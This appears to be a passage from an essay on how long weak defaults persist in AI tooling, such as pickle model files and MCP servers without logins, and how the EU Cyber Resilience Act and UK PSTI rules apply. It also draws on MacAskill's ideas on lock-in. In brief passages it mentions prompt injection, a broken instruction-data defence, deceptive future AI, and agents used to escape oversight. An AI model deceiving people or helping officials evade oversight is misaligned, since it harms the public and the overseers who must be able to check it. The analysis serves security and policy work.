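| PyTorch runs any code in a model file | 2022 | January 2025 | About 2 years | Libraries that turn the protection off |
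| Publishers save models as pickle files | September 2022 | By about 2025 for most popular new models | About 3 years | Many old files |
| MCP servers answer without a login | March 2025 | Not yet | 21 months so far | Thousands of open servers |

The length of the delay depends heavily on the starting date. Chrome's HTTP warning took 11 years if we count from late 2015, when free certificates arrived, instead of from 1994.

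The table omits two weaknesses. Browser makers made content sniffing safer in stages, so it has no clear end date. For the mixing of instructions and data in AI chat formats, the period the table measures has not started, because no model yet separates them reliably.

AI developers may correct weak defaults much faster than browser makers did, since two organisations controlled much of what people used to save and load models, and AI agents can now rewrite old programs quickly. The table can't confirm this, because AI conventions are too new for any default to have lasted twenty years. The short lifetimes in the table are those of defaults that have already ended, and MCP's missing login may still last a long time.

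The web cases are probably biased in the other direction, because people remember the defaults that lasted. Suppose developers introduce ten weak defaults every year, of which nine last one year and one lasts twenty. At any moment, 9 short-lived and 20 long-lived defaults are in use. More than two thirds of the weak defaults in use are therefore long-lived, although only a tenth of new ones are.

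Six chosen cases cannot support a precise forecast. A reasonable guess is that a weak AI default will last two to five years if one organisation controls it and can change it without breaking much. If thousands of independent owners have to act, or if a powerful company earns money from the weak setting, ten to thirty years seems more likely. Either way, the old files and servers will outlast the default.

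### What shortens a default's life

A dominant vendor can end a weak default fastest, by changing its own product. PyTorch did this in one release, and Google did it with Chrome 154. Neither had to persuade its users first, although each waited until the change would interrupt few enough people. This works only if the vendor wants the change, as Google's reversals on cookies showed.

Expiry dates help when someone can enforce them. AI companies shut down most closed models within a year or two, and any weakness in a model's training disappears with it. Google can make Chrome reject certain certificate keys after a set date. MCP's maintainers can set a removal date for an old feature, but they cannot switch off a server that still uses it.

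Another remedy is a conformance test, which checks whether a product follows a specification. These tests usually check compatibility, but they could also check safety. A test of an MCP server could send `tools/list` without a token and fail any server that returned the list, unless it was meant to be public. A test of Open Responses could make a model call a forbidden tool and check that the server blocked the call. Passing would matter only if customers or online marketplaces demanded it, since the owner of a neglected server otherwise has no reason to run the test.

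### Secure by default in law

Governments can require secure defaults. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Each product must "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", and users must be able to reset it to its original state. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a product tailored to that customer.

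Manufacturers have to assess the risks of their own products and choose secure settings to match, since the Act does not list those settings. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, manufacturers must judge those risks against the Act's requirements, not their own costs or appetite for risk.

The Act has been in force since December 2024, but this duty does not apply until 11 December 2027. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* gives both dates and describes the July 2026 guidance as non-binding.

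Britain acted earlier on a narrower problem. Some manufacturers used to give every camera or router of the same model the same password, so a criminal who knew it could log in to all of them. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (UK Government, 2023) requires passwords to be "unique per product" or "defined by the user of the product". Manufacturers cannot meet this requirement by counting upwards from `password1` or by using a serial number without properly scrambling it.

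The UK Government made these regulations on 14 September 2023, and they took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover consumer products that can connect to the internet, along with products that can connect to those. The IoT Security Foundation's *UK PSTI Executive Brief* (2024) lists penalties of up to £10 million.

Both laws act on the manufacturer, who can change a setting for every customer at once, so they suit defaults that last because users never change them. The laws also give manufacturers a reason to prevent harm to people who are not their customers, which the market often fails to do.

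### How far the laws reach AI software

Most of the AI interfaces that developers share fall outside both laws:

| AI software | EU secure-by-default duty | UK password rule |
|---|---|---|
| A connected toy with an AI model | Yes | Yes, for any passwords it has |
| A paid AI app that people install | Yes | Only as part of a connected consumer product |
| A model that the app's maker runs remotely | Yes, if the app needs it to work | Generally no |
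| A model that the app's maker rents from another company | Probably not | No |
| A chatbot that people reach only through a web browser | Generally no | No |
| Free, open-source software that nobody sells or monetises | No, though some organisations have lighter duties | Only as part of a connected consumer product |

Whether the European law covers software depends heavily on where the software runs. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that an app on a customer's phone is a product, while software that the customer accesses but that runs elsewhere is not. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) likewise excludes standalone online services.

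A remote service does count if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's maker developed it or took responsibility for its development. If OpenAI sells an app that cannot answer questions without OpenAI's own model, the Act probably covers the service behind the app. If a small company's app sends the same questions to OpenAI, the Act probably doesn't cover the model, because the small company did not develop it. The app itself must still be secure by default. Larger cloud companies also have duties under a separate European directive on network security.

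The Act treats free software differently because volunteers write much of it. PyTorch and MCP's official libraries are free to download, so the Act would generally not treat them as commercial products. An organisation that supports such software for commercial use may be an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and faces no fines under the Act. The foundations that host PyTorch and MCP might qualify. A company that builds the libraries into a product it sells must check them for security problems and make the whole product comply, so commercial pressure could still indirectly affect the libraries' defaults.

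It is also unclear whether a set of model weights is software on its own, because the Act defines software as the part of a system that consists of computer code. A pickle file contains instructions, but a safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of them. A program that loads and runs the weights is plainly software.

The Act is also about cybersecurity. It does not cover whether a chatbot should refuse to explain how to make a weapon, and a content filter that is off by default would not normally break its rules. It is more relevant to the problems of AI agents. It requires protection against unauthorised access, for example through authentication, so a company that sold an MCP server in 2028 would struggle to justify leaving the login off. It also requires protection of commands and data from changes the user has not authorised. A regulator might try to apply that requirement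 to prompt injection, but nobody knows whether a court would agree.

The UK rule would have done little to secure MCP servers even if it had covered them. It sets standards for passwords but does not require products to use passwords, and it excludes API keys.

Neither law removes what is already in use. The European duty applies to products that were on the market before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Orrick notes that later downloads of the same version do not count as placing a new product on the market, so a company can apparently keep supplying an old version with a weak default. The Act should at least not discourage repairs. Addleshaw Goddard reports that an update will not usually count as a substantial modification if it adds no new risks and does not change the product's purpose, and most changes to a safer setting should meet both conditions.

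### From decades to forever

A law that takes effect in 2027 can shorten a default that would otherwise last until 2040. The philosopher William MacAskill writes about much longer periods. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he compared society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may "cool, set, and become much harder to change". Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes his phrase for this pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity", and calls the claim contentious.

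MacAskill was especially interested in value lock-in, in which the values that govern people's actions stop changing. The economist Robin Hanson agreed with most of MacAskill's book but disagreed mainly with this idea in his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*.

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman proposed a way it could happen in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. MacAskill retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a government that dominates the world:

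1. The government writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it.
2. It gives the AGI power over the police and the military, which by then consist largely of AI systems and robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
4. As later AI systems learn and change, the government reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution.

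Human institutions drift because their founders die and successors reinterpret the rules. This government could consult its original interpreter forever.

Finnveden and his colleagues use "lock-in" differently from economists. They call a feature of the world locked in once people can be much surer than before how it will turn out in the long run. This doesn't require that a better alternative exist or that anyone face a switching cost. For example, a country's leaders might be free to change its values at any time but never want to.

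MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" and sets a demanding standard for it. The outcome must be one that could easily have been different, its effects must last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and they must predictably raise or lower how good we should expect that future to be. He is answering critics who think that the effects of almost anything people do now, short of causing or preventing extinction, will eventually fade.

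A weak AI default could easily have turned out differently, since Anthropic might have launched MCP with a login. But it falls far short on duration, because a million years is more than 30,000 times the longest lifetime in the table, 32 years. MacAskill's government also has an enforcer that wants the arrangement to continue and can stop anyone who tries to leave. A file format has no such enforcer, and nobody punished the publishers who gave up pickle.

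### Harm before the fix

A default does not have to last forever to have a permanent effect, because something irreversible could happen while it is in use. Suppose that a weak default adds a probability `p` of a permanent catastrophe each year, and developers replace it after `T` years. If the risk is the same every year, the total added probability is:

`1 − (1 − p)ᵀ`

If a weak default adds a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the total added risk is about 0.2 percent after two years, 1 percent after ten, and 3 percent after thirty. Replacing the default after two years instead of ten would avoid most of the added risk.

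The risk might instead grow as AI systems become more capable and people give them more authority. Suppose that it starts at only 0.01 percent a year but doubles annually:

| Years before replacement | Total if the risk stays at 0.1% a year | Total if it starts at 0.01% and doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.9% |

In the last column, the tenth year adds almost as much risk as the first nine together. A default that looked harmless for five years could then become urgent to replace, and a one-year delay would matter more than before. The risk cannot keep doubling for long, and developers would probably respond to warning signs.

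All these numbers are invented, and a realistic value for `p` is hard to choose. `p` must include only the risk that the default itself adds. If an agent could do the same damage with a login as without one, the missing login adds no risk. None of the defaults in the first table is known to have caused a catastrophe on this scale. Stolen passwords and tracked browsing can be terrible for the people affected, but a society recovers from them.

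Some AI agent settings are more worrying in this respect. Permission to act without approval matters little when an agent books restaurants, but much more when it operates a power grid. If developers carry that default over without reconsidering it, `p` could rise sharply.

MacAskill's views would reduce the long-term importance of preventing human extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. If each chance is one half and they are independent, there is a one-in-four chance that the region stays empty. Someone who expected those civilisations to be as good as ours would then value preventing extinction at about a quarter of the usual figure. The loss would still be very large, and the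 people alive at the time would die.

This is the stronger of the two arguments that a temporary default could matter permanently. It requires only a real chance of irreversible harm in the next decade or so, not a theory of how conventions survive for millennia.

### Early conventions and later institutions

The other possibility is that a convention disappears but shapes what replaces it. MacAskill describes how a short hold on power could become a permanent one. A world government secures its position for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After `n` periods, the government has lasted:

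`10 × (2ⁿ − 1)` years

Twenty periods come to about 10.5 million years. If the government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A technical default with a 90 percent chance of surviving each decade has the same 12 percent chance of lasting twenty decades, or only 200 years. Its chance of lasting 10 million years is practically zero.

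The difference is that the government uses each period to make the next one longer. Technical conventions also become more entrenched while they are growing, since each new program that relies on a format makes the format harder to abandon. But this growth eventually slows, and a new kind of product can make the format and the programs that rely on it obsolete. Internet Explorer once had more than 95 percent of browser usage and later lost it.

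A default would be more likely to escape this limit if it affected who holds power. Suppose AI agents came to do much of a government's routine work, and the standard way of connecting them let the operator give secret instructions and kept no record. An official who wanted to avoid oversight could use that arrangement to weaken courts or rivals, and then make sure nobody changed it. The standard would have helped create its own enforcer, which file formats lack. A default that stores chat replies for too long seems much less likely to lead to this.

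MacAskill offers a hopeful example. The framers of the US Constitution wrote down liberal values that have survived, in modified form, for more than 250 years. If the United States led the development of AGI and built those values into AI-enforced institutions, the framers would have influenced the very long-term future without planning to. This chain of events may not happen, and a constitution states what people value far more directly than a request format does. Still, the example is a reason to pay more attention to early rules about who can instruct, inspect and stop an AI system than to most other defaults.

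### Turnover, training and rules made too early

AI models are replaced quickly, so a weakness in any one model will probably be temporary. Replacing a model does much less to fix a weakness in a request format, because the new model usually accepts the same requests as its predecessor. The Chat Completions format, for example, has already outlasted many of the models it was first used with.

The wide differences between Google's own models in Gray Swan's tests suggest that interfaces may also matter less than training. A better default in the request format would not make a deceptive future system honest. But training a model well does not protect a calendar server that strangers can access without going through the model.

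For someone deciding what to work on, this means most interface defaults are a minor part of long-term AI safety. The exceptions are defaults that limit what an AI system can do when its training has failed, such as approval steps, restricted permissions and reliable records.

Trying to settle even these too early is also risky. South Korea introduced its certificate requirement for online banking as a safety rule, but it ended up keeping people on less safe software.

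AI security is changing faster than online banking did. If a law had required MCP's March 2025 login rules, companies would have had to keep using a registration method that the project has since marked for removal. A 2024 law requiring StruQ's way of separating instructions from data would have mandated a defence that Nasr and colleagues broke a year later. Companies might then have spent money proving compliance when they needed a different defence.

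The Cyber Resilience Act reduces this danger by stating goals and leaving the methods open. Its preamble calls the requirements "objective-oriented and technology-neutral". The European Commission must also report on how the law is working by 11 December 2030 and every four years after that. This approach leaves developers less certain about what to do, since "secure by default" gives them much less guidance than an instruction to turn on a particular login method. Technical standards can fill in the details and are easier to revise than a law. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced the first such standard.

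MacAskill sees a similar danger in making moral views permanent. He suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations growing up without their elders' assumptions. If people could design the values of every new mind, they might preserve the errors of their own time. A safety rule for AI agents is a much smaller matter, but the people who set it can be wrong in the same way, particularly if they set it before anyone has much experience with those agents.

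### Good defaults last too

The forces that preserve weak defaults also preserve strong ones. Most people will leave Chrome's new HTTP warning on for the same reason they left third-party cookies on. As more publishers use safetensors, more tools will be built for it, and anyone who wants to bring back a format that runs hidden code will have to persuade everybody else. An AI provider that wanted to drop a widely shared approval step might find that its customers' programs and staff depended on it.

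This makes the period before a convention spreads unusually valuable. If Anthropic had included a login in MCP's first version, it would have had some extra work and perhaps lost some early users, but thousands of server owners would not have had to add one later.

A good default can become weak. Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys in certification authorities' certificates, although they were a respectable choice for many years. Google can retire them quickly because it controls which certificates Chrome accepts and the authorities can issue new certificates automatically. Developers who want an AI default to stay safe should therefore plan how to replace it, for instance by including a version number that lets both sides of a connection refuse an old method.
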